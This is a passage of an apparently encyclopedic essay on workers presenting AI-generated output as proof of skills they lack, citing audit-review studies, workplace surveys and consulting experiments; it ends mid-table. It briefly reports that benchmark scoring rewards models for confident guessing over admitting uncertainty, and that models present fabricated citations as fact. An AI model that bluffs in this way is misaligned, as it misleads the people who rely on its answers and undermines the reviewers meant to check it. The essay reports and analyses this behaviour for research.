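# AI output as cover for missing expertise inside organizations

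## How organizations check work, and where AI output enters

Organizations rarely use one person's work before someone else checks it. A colleague reads the code, a senior doctor reviews the trainee's diagnosis, or a partner signs the report. These checks catch mistakes and show the organization who can do the work. Language models, the AI systems that write text and code on request, put both functions in doubt, because a worker can now submit a competent-looking report without being able to write it or judge whether it is right. AI output serves as *cover* when others accept it as evidence of a competence that the submitter lacks and the organization relies on, whether or not the submitter intends to deceive anyone.

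### One report and its chain of review

Suppose a water utility asks a consulting firm whether to replace its 400 pumps now or wait ten years. An analyst at the firm collects the utility's maintenance records, reads studies of pump failure, builds a spreadsheet of costs and drafts a sixty-page report that recommends waiting. The draft goes to a manager, then to a partner, who signs it, and then to the client.

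The analyst first checks the figures against the records, then passes them to the manager, who asks whether the method suits the question, recalculates some totals and queries any number that looks odd. The manager does not reopen every study in the footnotes, but trusts that the analyst read them and copied the figures correctly. The partner reads the summary and the recommendation, asks whether they answer the client's question and whether the firm could defend them in public, and trusts that the manager challenged the analysis. The client knows its own pumps and may spot a statement that contradicts its experience. But it hired the firm because it could not do the analysis itself, so it relies on the firm's reputation for most of the sixty pages.

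*The AQuA Book* (2025), the British Government Analysis Function's manual for checking analysis, describes much the same chain. It defines four roles: an analyst who does the work and tests it, an assurer who reviews it independently, an approver who scrutinises what both have done, and a commissioner who asked for the analysis and accepts it as fit for use. One person may hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The manual says that peer reviewers should be "independent, skilled and competent" but that such people can be hard to find, and it recommends training and mentoring to fill gaps in skill. Someone can still be named assurer without having the skill the role requires.

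Auditing firms have a similar hierarchy of staff auditors, seniors and managers, and experiments show that different ranks tend to catch different errors. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, had auditors look for errors in a hypothetical set of workpapers, the documents that record what an auditor did and concluded. Staff auditors were more accurate on mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum, and seniors on conceptual ones, such as an unsuitable method. The combined reviews of a staff auditor and a senior found more errors than those of two auditors of the same rank. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found that seniors and managers also caught errors the other missed when both worked in the industry they specialised in. A second review is therefore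 worthwhile when the second reviewer knows something the first does not.

Reviewers' trust in a piece of work depends partly on who prepared it. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, asked audit managers to rate memos by two of their own seniors, one whom the firm considered outstanding and one average, first with names attached and later without. Managers whom the firm rated average preferred the outstanding senior's memo only when they could see the name, while outstanding managers showed no such effect. But familiarity can also help reviewers. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, found that reviewers redid more of the work of people they did not know but caught no more misjudged individual items. On a complex task, reviewers who knew the preparer were better at catching wrong overall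 conclusions. Knowing who prepared the work can help a reviewer decide where to look, provided the reviewer's beliefs about that person are true.

### A result, and evidence about its author

The manager who reads the pump report learns its recommendation, to wait ten years, and also gets evidence that the analyst can find the relevant studies, build a cost model and explain it. The firm uses the recommendation to serve the client. It uses the evidence about the analyst to decide how closely to check the analyst's next report, whom to put on a harder job and, some years later, whom to make a manager who reviews others.

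*Coaching Today's Auditors* describes audit workpaper review as having two aims, to detect the preparer's errors and to develop the preparer's abilities. In its experiment, 132 audit seniors reviewed a workpaper in which researchers had planted errors. Seniors whose comments did more to teach the preparer also found more of the errors. This is an association, and conscientious reviewers may simply do both, but it gives no sign that teaching comes at the expense of checking. Review takes up to 30 percent of audit supervisors' hours according to the same study, and more than half of managers' hours according to Bamber and Ramsay's *Workpaper Reviews*.

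The second reading depends on the rarely stated inference that adequate work must have come from someone who did it adequately. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, argue that generative AI weakens this inference, since the same document can now result from very different amounts of effort, attention and judgment. They analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that the AI company Anthropic had released. One worker who "had AI do all the work" on a database design reported that colleagues now come to them for knowledge of the subject. Those colleagues had taken the design as evidence of the worker's own knowledge. The interviews record what workers told an AI interviewer, so they establish that such cases occur but give little indication of how often, or of what the colleagues thought.

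### Where a language model enters

The most obvious place for AI output to enter is the analyst's desk. The analyst gives a model the maintenance records and the client's question, and receives a literature review, a spreadsheet and a draft. The analyst's job then changes from producing the work to reviewing it, and the manager may not know. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It (2026)*, a study of how workers learn to use generative AI, describes removing the signs of AI use as a skill that some of them cultivate. AI output can also enter later. A manager may ask a model to list the draft's weaknesses, a partner may read an AI summary instead of the report, and the client may ask another model whether the advice is sound.

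If the analyst passes the draft on without checking it, someone else still has to check it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace? (2026)*, 187 respondents, about 19 percent, said AI shifts work to the recipient more than it removes it. One complained of colleagues who forward polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

The specifics need checking because models produce hallucinations, which are invented or false content presented as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so a model that has not retained the date can only produce a plausible one. Under the paper's assumptions,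 if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests thus reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring so that it no longer penalizes admitting uncertainty.

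More accurate models do not necessarily have lower hallucination rates. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, so a model with little factual knowledge can score well by declining often. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 on its page *All evaluations* as the most accurate model on its test of factual knowledge, with 67 percent of answers right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent.

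Invented facts are only one kind of error, and perhaps the easiest to catch. Three could sit in the pump report at once:

- A footnote cites a study showing that 2 percent of pumps fail each year. Nobody ever wrote that study.
- The spreadsheet applies the 2 percent to all 400 pumps and forecasts 80 failures in ten years. The multiplication is right. But the utility's pumps are old, and if old pumps fail at 6 percent a year the figure is 240.
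- The utility has promised its regulator to close half its pumping stations within five years. Its own staff know this, and nobody typed it into the model.

None of these is visible in the prose. A junior analyst who did not understand pump wear might have written a hesitant or muddled paragraph about it, and an experienced manager would have stopped to question it. The model's paragraph reads as smoothly as the rest. *HAIF (2026)*, a proposed framework for teams that combine people and AI, argues that polished output therefore gets less scrutiny when it needs more, though this is a claim rather than a measured result.

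Such errors have passed review at firms that sell expertise. According to Fortune (2025), a Deloitte report for the Australian government falsely attributed a quotation to a judge. Ghani, writing in an accountancy magazine, lists hallucinated references at EY and inaccurate case studies at KPMG. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports made-up sources at PwC, and *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar accusation against Accenture.

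The usual safeguard against this is human oversight, in which people monitor, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. In the pump case, the analyst, the manager, the partner and the client provide that oversight, whether or not they see it as their role. An employer can give reviewers the authority to reject a draft and the time to read it, but neither helps a reviewer who does not know that old pumps fail more often than new ones.

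### The argument in five premises

The worry about cover and oversight can be set out as an argument:

1. A worker can submit acceptable work that the same worker could neither do nor check.
2. Finished work therefore stops showing who is competent.
3. Catching the errors that remain takes that same competence.
4. Reliance on AI reduces the supply of it.
5. Further layers of review do not make up the loss.

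*Conclusion:* oversight that presumes capable reviewers can fail without anyone noticing.

The first premise is that people using AI can produce work beyond their own skill that passes ordinary review, but cannot find and explain its faults without AI. Both claims are empirical, and researchers could test them by giving people tasks beyond their skill, letting them use AI, and then examining them without it. The premise fails if either claim is false.

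The second premise assumes that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers' finished work. Even if weak workers can now produce acceptable work, strong ones might use the same tools to produce something visibly better, and managers could still tell them apart. *Performance Manipulation (2026)*, a study of hiring and other contests, argues that the gap does narrow for standardised tasks, because when a candidate can produce a competent deliverable in minutes, its quality no longer reliably indicates expertise. But high-ability participants in the same study put in about twice as much creative effort as low-ability ones, and only marginally more of the routine effort that AI replaces, so work that demands creative effort may still indicate expertise. Evidence that ratings of AI-assisted work predict unassisted skill as well as ratings of older work did would refute the premise.

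The third premise is partly a point of logic, since nobody can recognise an answer as wrong without some standard of what a right one looks like. Stein's essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes two problems for users without that standard. They cannot tell good output from bad, and they get no hint that an error has occurred, so nothing prompts them to look again. How much competence it takes to catch a given error is an empirical question. Anyone with a library catalogue can discover that the pump study does not exist, but it takes an engineer to recognise that the 6 percent is wrong. Surface validation, checking that output is plausible and well formed, needs little knowledge of the field, whereas substantive validation, checking that it is right for the case at hand, needs a good deal. The premise would be false if reviewers from outside a field, equipped with checklists and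 software, found as many planted errors of substance as specialists do.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who had used AI did worse once it was gone, and others in which AI use raised students' unaided test scores, with the gain still present a week later. Design and manner of use seem to matter a great deal. Most of the studies run for minutes to weeks and measure individuals, so the effects on organizations are largely inferred. One of the paper's propositions would test the premise in teams. Teams whose AI tools have replaced practice, or the written record of what the tools encode, should lose more performance during an outage than teams that kept up both. If they lose no more, and if workers who rely on AI for years keep or gain unassisted skill, that would be evidence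 against the premise. An organization might also be able to hire people with the skills it no longer develops, as long as those skills are still being developed elsewhere.

In the audit experiments, added layers of review caught more errors when each layer brought different knowledge. The fifth premise is therefore limited to cases where the manager and the partner lack the same knowledge the analyst lacks, or where each checks less carefully because the others will also check. It would be false if added layers of AI-reliant reviewers caught most of the planted errors that the first layer missed.

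Together, the premises imply that nobody notices the missing expertise, though none of them implies this alone. A reviewer's approval is also finished work, so if finished work no longer shows who is competent, an approval no longer shows that a competent person read the report. A manager can get well-phrased comments on the draft from a model, just as the analyst got the draft. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)*, a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes the same outward calm when reviewers have too much to read. They keep approving work, throughput holds up, and the institution appears to function from outside. *Innovating with Generative AI (2026)* expects the missing judgment to stay hidden until a truly novel problem requires it.

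How long a failure stays hidden depends heavily on the kind of work. When a program crashes on its first run, people learn the same day that its reviewer missed an error. If most errors surfaced that quickly, the conclusion would be wrong even if all five premises were true. But the utility that waits ten years to replace its pumps may take several years to learn that the forecast was too low, and by then the analyst may well be reviewing other people's reports.

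## What it means to use AI output as cover

The analyst who let a model write the pump report used it as cover only if the manager and the partner took the report as evidence that the analyst is competent with pumps. The analyst must also lack that competence, and the firm must rely on the analyst having it.

Intention makes no difference. A manager who thinks the analyst understands pump wear will check the forecast less closely whether the analyst lied, kept quiet or made an honest mistake, and the error does the utility the same harm.

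Whether AI output is cover depends on which competence the firm relies on, and that may not be the ability to do the work from scratch. Suppose the firm only needs the analyst to check a model's forecast against the maintenance records. An analyst who can do that has the competence the firm relies on, even if they could never have built the forecast. The same report becomes cover if the firm takes it as proof that the analyst can design forecasts and puts the analyst in charge of that work.

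Clients who hire freelancers make a similar distinction. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, asked freelancers and clients which uses of AI they considered minor. Freelancers typically included AI-assisted data analysis as long as the data were not sensitive. Clients' answers depended on the job. If they had hired a data scientist, they saw handing the analysis to a model as a major use, because the analysis was what they were paying for.

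### Practices that resemble cover

Much AI use is ordinary assistance, as when a model corrects the grammar in the pump report and nobody uses the report to judge the writer's grammar. Having a model write a whole program can also be assistance. If the engineer reads every line and fixes the errors, a manager who concludes that the engineer understands the program is right.

In open delegation, readers know who or what did the work. A head of department who presents a team's figures to the board does not pretend to have calculated them. An analyst can delegate to a model just as openly, by telling the manager that the model produced the pump failure forecast and that someone who knows pumps should check it.

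Ghostwriting seems closer to cover, because one person's words go out under another's name. Van Nuenen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman between the animator, who utters the words, the author, who composes them, and the principal, whose position they express. When a press secretary gives a speech, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriters are the author, and the office is the principal. The podium and the official seal make this plain, so nobody takes the speech as evidence that the press secretary can write. A student who buys an essay gives no such sign, so the teacher wrongly concludes that the student wrote it. But the person who wrote the essay does know the subject, whereas there may be nobody in the chain who understands the pump forecast when a model writes it.

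Competent workers also use AI in secret. A software developer in the same interviews did not tell the employer that a task took only 16 minutes, and used the rest of the day to extend a weekend. Developers at the company shared their AI tools with one another and hid them from management. The employer was wrong about how long the work takes, which matters for planning and pay, but by the developer's account was right that the developer could do it.

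*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. A third said they exaggerate their AI skills, and a third said they play down how much AI helps them. Workers who exaggerate are usually describing themselves as better at operating the tool than they are. Using AI output as cover more often goes with playing down its help, because others then credit the worker with what the model did.

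### Workslop

In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab gave the name *workslop* to AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. They surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that 40 percent had received workslop in the previous month, and that each instance took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 per month for each employee, or more than $9 million a year for a large organization.

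About half of the respondents thought senders of workslop were less creative, capable and reliable. Workslop differs from cover mainly in that its recipient notices something is wrong and thinks less of the sender, whereas cover protects or improves the sender's reputation. A document can serve as cover when it impresses a manager, then become workslop when a client's questions expose its flaws. Cover can also be good work, such as a correct forecast that a novice got from a model.

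The survey gives little idea of how common cover is. As Collins (2025) points out in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, the researchers asked about work that respondents "believe is AI-generated" and found unhelpful. Respondents would therefore have counted a human colleague's bad memo if they wrongly blamed AI for it, and missed an AI-generated report that they admired without suspecting its origin. Collins also objects to the cost estimate, because the researchers did not ask what the same colleagues would have sent without AI, or how much time good AI-generated work had saved.

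The figures for senders are just as uncertain. According to Axios, 18 percent of respondents who use AI at work admitted sending content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. The follow-up article *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) puts the share who do so at least some of the time at 53 percent. The lower figure presumably leaves out people who do it rarely. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its page *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents the survey and then advertises its own platform for getting better results from AI.

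### Four analysts

Cover is *deliberate* when the submitter knows that they lack a competence and that others will credit them with it, and lets this happen. It is *sincere* when the submitter is unaware of one or both of these facts. Four analysts could hand in the same pump report and differ only in what they know and what they tell the manager.

| Analyst | Can judge the forecast? | Manager's belief about the analyst | Cover? |
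|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who hides AI use | Yes | True | No |
| Novice who discloses AI use | No | Depends on what the novice disclosed | Only if the manager still assumes a competent check |
| Novice who hides AI use | No | False | Yes, deliberate |
| Novice who believes they understand the output | No | False | Yes, sincere |

The pump expert's forecast is not cover, even if using the model broke the firm's rules or a promise to the client that people would do the work. A manager who trusts the forecast is trusting someone who can tell a good forecast from a bad one. This reasoning applies only within the expert's own field. If the report also has a chapter on financing that the model wrote and the expert could not assess, that chapter may well be cover.

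How a novice words the disclosure matters a lot. An expert who checked every figure and a novice who could check none can both truthfully say "I used AI for this." A manager who hears it may picture the expert and go on believing that someone competent has looked at the 2 percent failure rate. The manager needs to know that the analyst cannot tell whether 2 percent is right for old pumps. The manager also has to pass the disclosure on with the draft, or the partner may still credit the analyst with knowing about pumps.

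*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* describes a real case similar to that of the novice who hides AI use. A social media manager who also worked in human resources used an AI tool to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula, and she thought he was a genius. He did not tell her how he had done it, and he felt this put him ahead because colleagues would now bring him their spreadsheet problems. If he could not have fixed the formula himself, his silence was deliberate cover, even though nobody asked and he told no lies.

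The novice who believes they understand the output is harder for a manager to deal with. Such an analyst has read the model's explanation of pump wear, followed each sentence, and wrongly concluded that they can judge it. If the manager asks whether they checked the forecast, they will honestly say yes. Asking the analyst about pumps might reveal the missing expertise, but asking about their honesty or their use of AI won't.

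AI output can also serve as cover unintentionally, when the person submitting it wrongly assumes the reader knows AI was used. Of the freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues studied, 63.5 percent believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time just by looking at the work. One reasoned that a client who said nothing had tacitly agreed to it. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in spotting AI at 3.11 on average on a five-point scale. Freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only if the client asked. So a freelancer who lacks the skill for a job may believe the client knows AI was used, while the client believes the freelancer did the work unaided.

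### What workers told an AI interviewer

The richest evidence on how workers manage such impressions comes from the 1,250 interviews that Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra analysed. Anthropic's model Claude conducted them, in conversations of 10 to 15 minutes, with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. The researchers looked for *opacity*, by which they mean that a piece of work no longer shows something about the worker that colleagues would normally read from it. They distinguished five kinds and recorded the share of interviews in which each was at least possible:

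- *Voice* (61.8 percent) concerns whether the words reflect the person who sent them. A teacher of young children gave a model samples of past observations so that it could write new ones for parents in the teacher's own style.
- *Provenance* (45.1 percent) concerns whether the worker can explain where the content came from and stand behind it. A scientist checked every reference, because about half the time the model supplied quotations that did not exist.
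- *Investment* (38.1 percent) concerns how much labour went into the work. One worker sometimes added a grammatical error to AI-written reports so that colleagues would see a human hand in them.
- *Vulnerability* (30.4 percent) concerns whether the worker is unsure of something.
- *Attention* (9.4 percent) concerns whether the worker was mentally present. A project lead described colleagues who skipped calls because an AI note-taker would summarise them.

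Vulnerability and provenance are the most directly relevant to using AI output as cover. When an employee hides their uncertainty, their manager loses a reason to look more closely, whereas hiding how little effort the work took may mean only that a skilled person saved time.

For each kind of opacity, the researchers also recorded whether workers resisted it, produced it or did some of both. In 93.2 percent of the vulnerability cases, workers hid their uncertainty or let it stay hidden, and in 1.8 percent they took care to keep it visible. They were far more protective of their style (voice) and their sources (provenance). Across those two kinds, workers produced opacity in 464 cases and avoided it in 344. Across the other three kinds, they produced it in 822 cases and avoided it in 50. Van Nuenen and colleagues suggest that detection explains part of the difference, since readers can spot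 a suspicious phrase or a false citation but can't see in a finished memo the hesitation that AI removed.

The 93.2 percent figure applies only to the 380 or so interviews in which vulnerability came up, not to all workers. Workers explicitly described concealing uncertainty in just 11 percent of those, or about 40 interviews. The rest described something that could conceal it, such as turning to a model when stuck. The finding is good evidence that workers take their doubts to a model without seeing this as hiding anything, but weaker evidence that they are keeping those doubts from a manager who needs to know.

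In one of the explicit cases, a medical student described asking OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, questions that the student was "too nervous to ask in real life". The student also used it to check a diagnosis and treatment plan before presenting them to the attending, the senior doctor in charge. Part of an attending's job is to hear a student's doubts and teach from them, and that teaching can be lost when the student takes the doubts to a tool instead.

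It is unclear from the interview whether the student was using the tool as cover. A student who learns from the tool's answer and can then defend the plan has gained the competence that the attending sees. But the attending hears the same confident presentation from a student who repeats the answer without gaining that competence, and may then give that student less supervision than is safe.

A worker may never find out that someone has noticed their use of AI. The owner of a small handyman business told the interviewer that their graphic designer was just using AI. The owner did not confront her, but began writing her instructions as if for a model and wondered whether to "skip the middleman". The owner may have been wrong about her use of AI, and the designer had no chance to show what she could do herself.

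The study is limited by its reliance on what people recruited from crowdwork platforms said about their own behaviour. They were talking to a machine that had no power over their careers, which may have made them franker than they would be with a manager. A model, GPT-5.4, also did most of the coding. Two people coded 50 of the interviews themselves and agreed exactly with the model on 83.2 and 85.6 percent of their judgments about whether a kind of opacity was present. Agreement on provenance was poor, at 0.24 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the people identified it somewhat more often than the model did. The main contrast is better supported, since both people's coding, like the model's, showed workers protecting style and sources more than signs of effort, attention and doubt.

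### How many workers hide or fail to check AI output

The interviews are better evidence of how concealment works than of how common it is. The largest source on how common it is is a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66 percent had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and half said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues or supervisors. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used AI and 55 percent had passed off AI-generated material as their own.

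If the 66 and 61 percent refer to the same group of workers, at least 27 percent did both at some time, since the two figures add up to 127, though not necessarily on the same piece of work. The survey also does not distinguish a worker who once sent an unchecked email from one who hands in unchecked forecasts every week. And since the researchers did not test anyone's skill, it cannot distinguish experts who hide AI use from novices who do. The survey is good evidence that the conditions for cover are widespread, but it does not count cases of it. A research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia funds Lockey's position and also provides funding to Gillespie.

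Hinds and colleagues asked workers a question that bears more directly on competence. In their survey, 41 percent said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they could not explain if asked. The share was 24 percent among light users of AI and 54 percent among heavy users. Someone who cannot explain a piece of work very probably cannot check its substance either. The survey does not show whether anyone took the work as a sign of competence or needed the worker to be competent. The report appears on the website of Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform.

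More recent evidence suggests that workers are becoming more open. In a survey of 1,006 American knowledge workers in April and May 2026, nearly 80 percent said they were entirely transparent about AI use with managers and peers, according to the software company Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. This is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne figures, although the two sets of figures cover different countries, and people who are usually open can still have hidden AI use once. If the trend is real, it reduces secret AI use more than it reduces the use of AI as cover, because a worker can be open about using AI without mentioning that they can't check its output.

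### Why workers conceal

Workers expect others to think less of them for using AI, and experiments suggest they are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to say which tool they had used.

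The researchers then tested whether such fears were justified. They gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups. The penalty therefore seems to come from using AI, not simply from needing help.

The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. In a hiring experiment, 1,718 people chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. They knew their own pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate performed. Participants who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who did not either, while frequent users tended to pick candidates who did. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for tasks that plainly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails.

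Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona measured trust instead, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Softer wording, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss. Evaluators who frequently used AI reacted the same way as others, unlike in the hiring experiment. The two teams measured different things, and a frequent user may well see a colleague's use of AI as a sign of competence but trust the work a little less.

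In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, and conclude that being open may be the better policy after all. But that depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose a worker loses twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing. A worker who cares only about the average loss then does better to stay silent if the chance of exposure is below one half. For a well-edited report that nobody has reason to doubt, many workers will put the chance far lower.

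Evaluators penalise people for disclosing AI use even when the work is the same. In the spring of 2026, Atlassian had 961 American knowledge workers rate a hypothetical colleague based on one email summarising a business proposal. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project when a note mentioned AI. The judgment that AI users are lazy almost disappeared among participants whose workplaces celebrate AI use, although these participants may differ from others in many ways. Nearly all these experiments had people judge strangers, and Reif thinks the penalty may be smaller among colleagues who know each other.

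*Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* reports three studies in which 1,678 people applied for a small paid job. Mandatory disclosure reduced the visible use of AI but led some applicants to use it covertly. Human resources professionals, unaware of the AI use, rated the covert users' applications highest. These applicants may have been more skilled to begin with. Even so, others who learned of their success would have had a reason to copy them, and the number of people who chose covert use nearly doubled as knowledge of the trade-off spread.

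In most of these experiments, evaluators penalised people for using AI without knowing whether they could have done the work alone. A skilled worker therefore has much the same reason to hide AI use as an unskilled one, and a manager who discovers it learns little about the worker's competence. Novices do have more to lose from disclosure because, as Van Nuenen and colleagues note, they gain most from AI and their unaided ability is under the closest scrutiny.

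People also have motives other than reputation. A trainee solicitor in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* avoided the subject because older colleagues looked down on AI. A cybersecurity engineer kept quiet because the employer's AI policy was still in draft. Niederhoffer and colleagues attribute workslop to overload and to workplaces where people do not feel safe admitting that they are unsure. In their data, trust within a team was associated with 61 percent less workslop. People who can admit without embarrassment that they don't understand something have less need to hide it with AI output.

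### When only the result matters

One objection is that none of this matters if the work is right. A software engineer in the same study said of his workplace, "However you did it, nobody cares." A data analyst at a mental health charity said that her colleagues just wanted the answer. On this view, the utility is paying for good advice about pumps, and what the analyst knows is not its concern. Employers already take this attitude to many tools, and do not mind that an accountant would struggle to do long division by hand.

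The objection holds when the recipient can check the result without trusting the person who submitted it and will not need that person's competence later. The spreadsheet formula nearly meets these conditions. The colleague could add up a few rows herself and see whether the total matched. If she only wanted a working formula, she was not relying on his knowledge of spreadsheets, so by definition he was not using AI output as cover. Her misplaced admiration was harmless, but it would not be if the office put him in charge of a financial model whose errors nobody else could see.

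The pump report fails on both counts. The utility has to decide now and will not know for years whether the forecast was right. Because it cannot yet tell whether the result is correct, it pays for a process that is likely to produce a correct one, and the analyst's knowledge of pumps is part of that process. It may also need the analyst again. If the regulator asks in March why the report assumes that 2 percent of pumps fail each year, somebody has to explain the figure and notice if the explanation shows it was wrong.

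Defenders of the objection can reply that reliability is what counts, whatever its source. If a model's forecasts are right more often than an experienced engineer's, the firm might serve its clients better with a novice and a model than with the engineer. That could well be true for some tasks, and for more of them as models improve. But this argument supports relying on the model because of its record with old pumps in utilities like this one, and the firm can build up that record only if it knows which forecasts came from the model. As long as the firm credits them to the analyst, it will not learn where the model goes wrong, and it will leave the job of catching those errors to an analyst who lacks the expertise to do it.

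## How far AI carries a worker beyond their own skill

An analyst who knows nothing about pumps can use a forecast as cover only if an AI model helps them produce one that passes for an engineer's. The argument's first premise is that workers can now produce such work with AI in fields they do not know, but still cannot find its faults on their own. Researchers have studied consultants and staff at a trading company to test whether workers can produce such work. The evidence that they cannot find its faults is thinner and mostly indirect.

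### Consultants doing data science

In the spring of 2024, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had some of its consultants attempt work that it normally gives to data scientists. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* that they gave a random half of the volunteers ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and brief training in using it for technical problems. The other half learned to use the websites that programmers ordinarily consult. More than 60 percent of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. Forty-four BCG data scientists did the same work without AI, and their average score was the benchmark.

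The analysis covers 487 consultants, each of whom did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- For the coding task, they wrote a program in the language Python that cleaned and combined two sets of order records and picked out the five top customers.
- For the statistics task, they worked through a series of AI-style outputs for a model that predicts whether a couple will take out a mortgage. They had to catch mistakes and explain, for instance, why a model was performing badly.
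- For the prediction task, they used past international football matches to build a forecasting model for an investment strategy, and judged how far an investor could rely on it.

The researchers built the tasks so that GPT-4 could help a consultant but would get the answer wrong on its own, which meant that a consultant who just copied its reply would fail.

On coding, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it and 14 points lower than data scientists, a difference that could be due to chance. On statistics, ChatGPT narrowed the gap between consultants and data scientists from 32 points to 12.

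The prediction task went less well. GPT-4 tended to misinterpret what the question meant by reliability, and the consultants knew too little to correct it. In its announcement of the results, BCG reported that consultants with ChatGPT were more likely to go wrong on this task than those without it. Their answers were still better on average, scoring 0.26 against the control group's 0.43 on a scale where 0 matches one of the data scientists' answers and 1 is unrelated to any of them. They were also 15 percentage points more likely to choose a suitable machine-learning method and apply it properly. These findings can all be true, because someone can find a better method with ChatGPT than they would have found alone and still misread the results.

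The researchers then took ChatGPT away and asked participants five short questions on related topics, such as how to filter rows of data in Python and the probability of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The group that had used ChatGPT did no better than the control group. Consultants who had just done the coding task did no better on the coding question than those who had not. The title therefore compares ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which adds to a person's strength only while they wear it. But the consultants had spent at most three hours on the tasks, and nobody had told them that a test would follow. BCG expects that people would learn from such work if they repeated it and intended to learn.

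Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. The gap between the work the consultants handed in and what they knew afterwards will stay relevant longer, because users need even less expertise with a stronger model.

On the first premise, the coding result is good evidence that people can produce work well beyond their training. The five questions are weaker evidence about whether they could have found the faults in that work, because nobody asked them to search their own programs for errors. The statistics task tests this more directly, since much of it consisted of checking AI output. The consultants were far worse at this than the data scientists without ChatGPT, which fits the premise, but they made up most of the difference when they used it. A novice who cannot check a model's statistics alone may therefore still catch many errors by asking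 a model about them.

The BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank that led the experiment, warned that employees working outside their field may not know enough to check what they produce, and so may not notice when the tool is wrong. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with deep knowledge of data science to evaluate the work of less technical members. Several of the researchers worked for BCG and one for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG at the time, but they still reported the awkward findings.

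Consultants who could already code did best. With ChatGPT they came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics, although according to BCG one of those tasks involved no coding. They brought something useful besides knowledge of Python, perhaps a habit of breaking a problem into parts they could test.

### Technologists writing for a trading website

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied when AI lets people from one occupation do the core work of another as well as its own members do. They ran an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company, in which employees wrote articles about investing for the company's website. Of the 78 participants, 12 were web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 were marketing specialists who did not write them but worked in a related job, and 40 were software developers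 and data scientists. Each person first outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools.

Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
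| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
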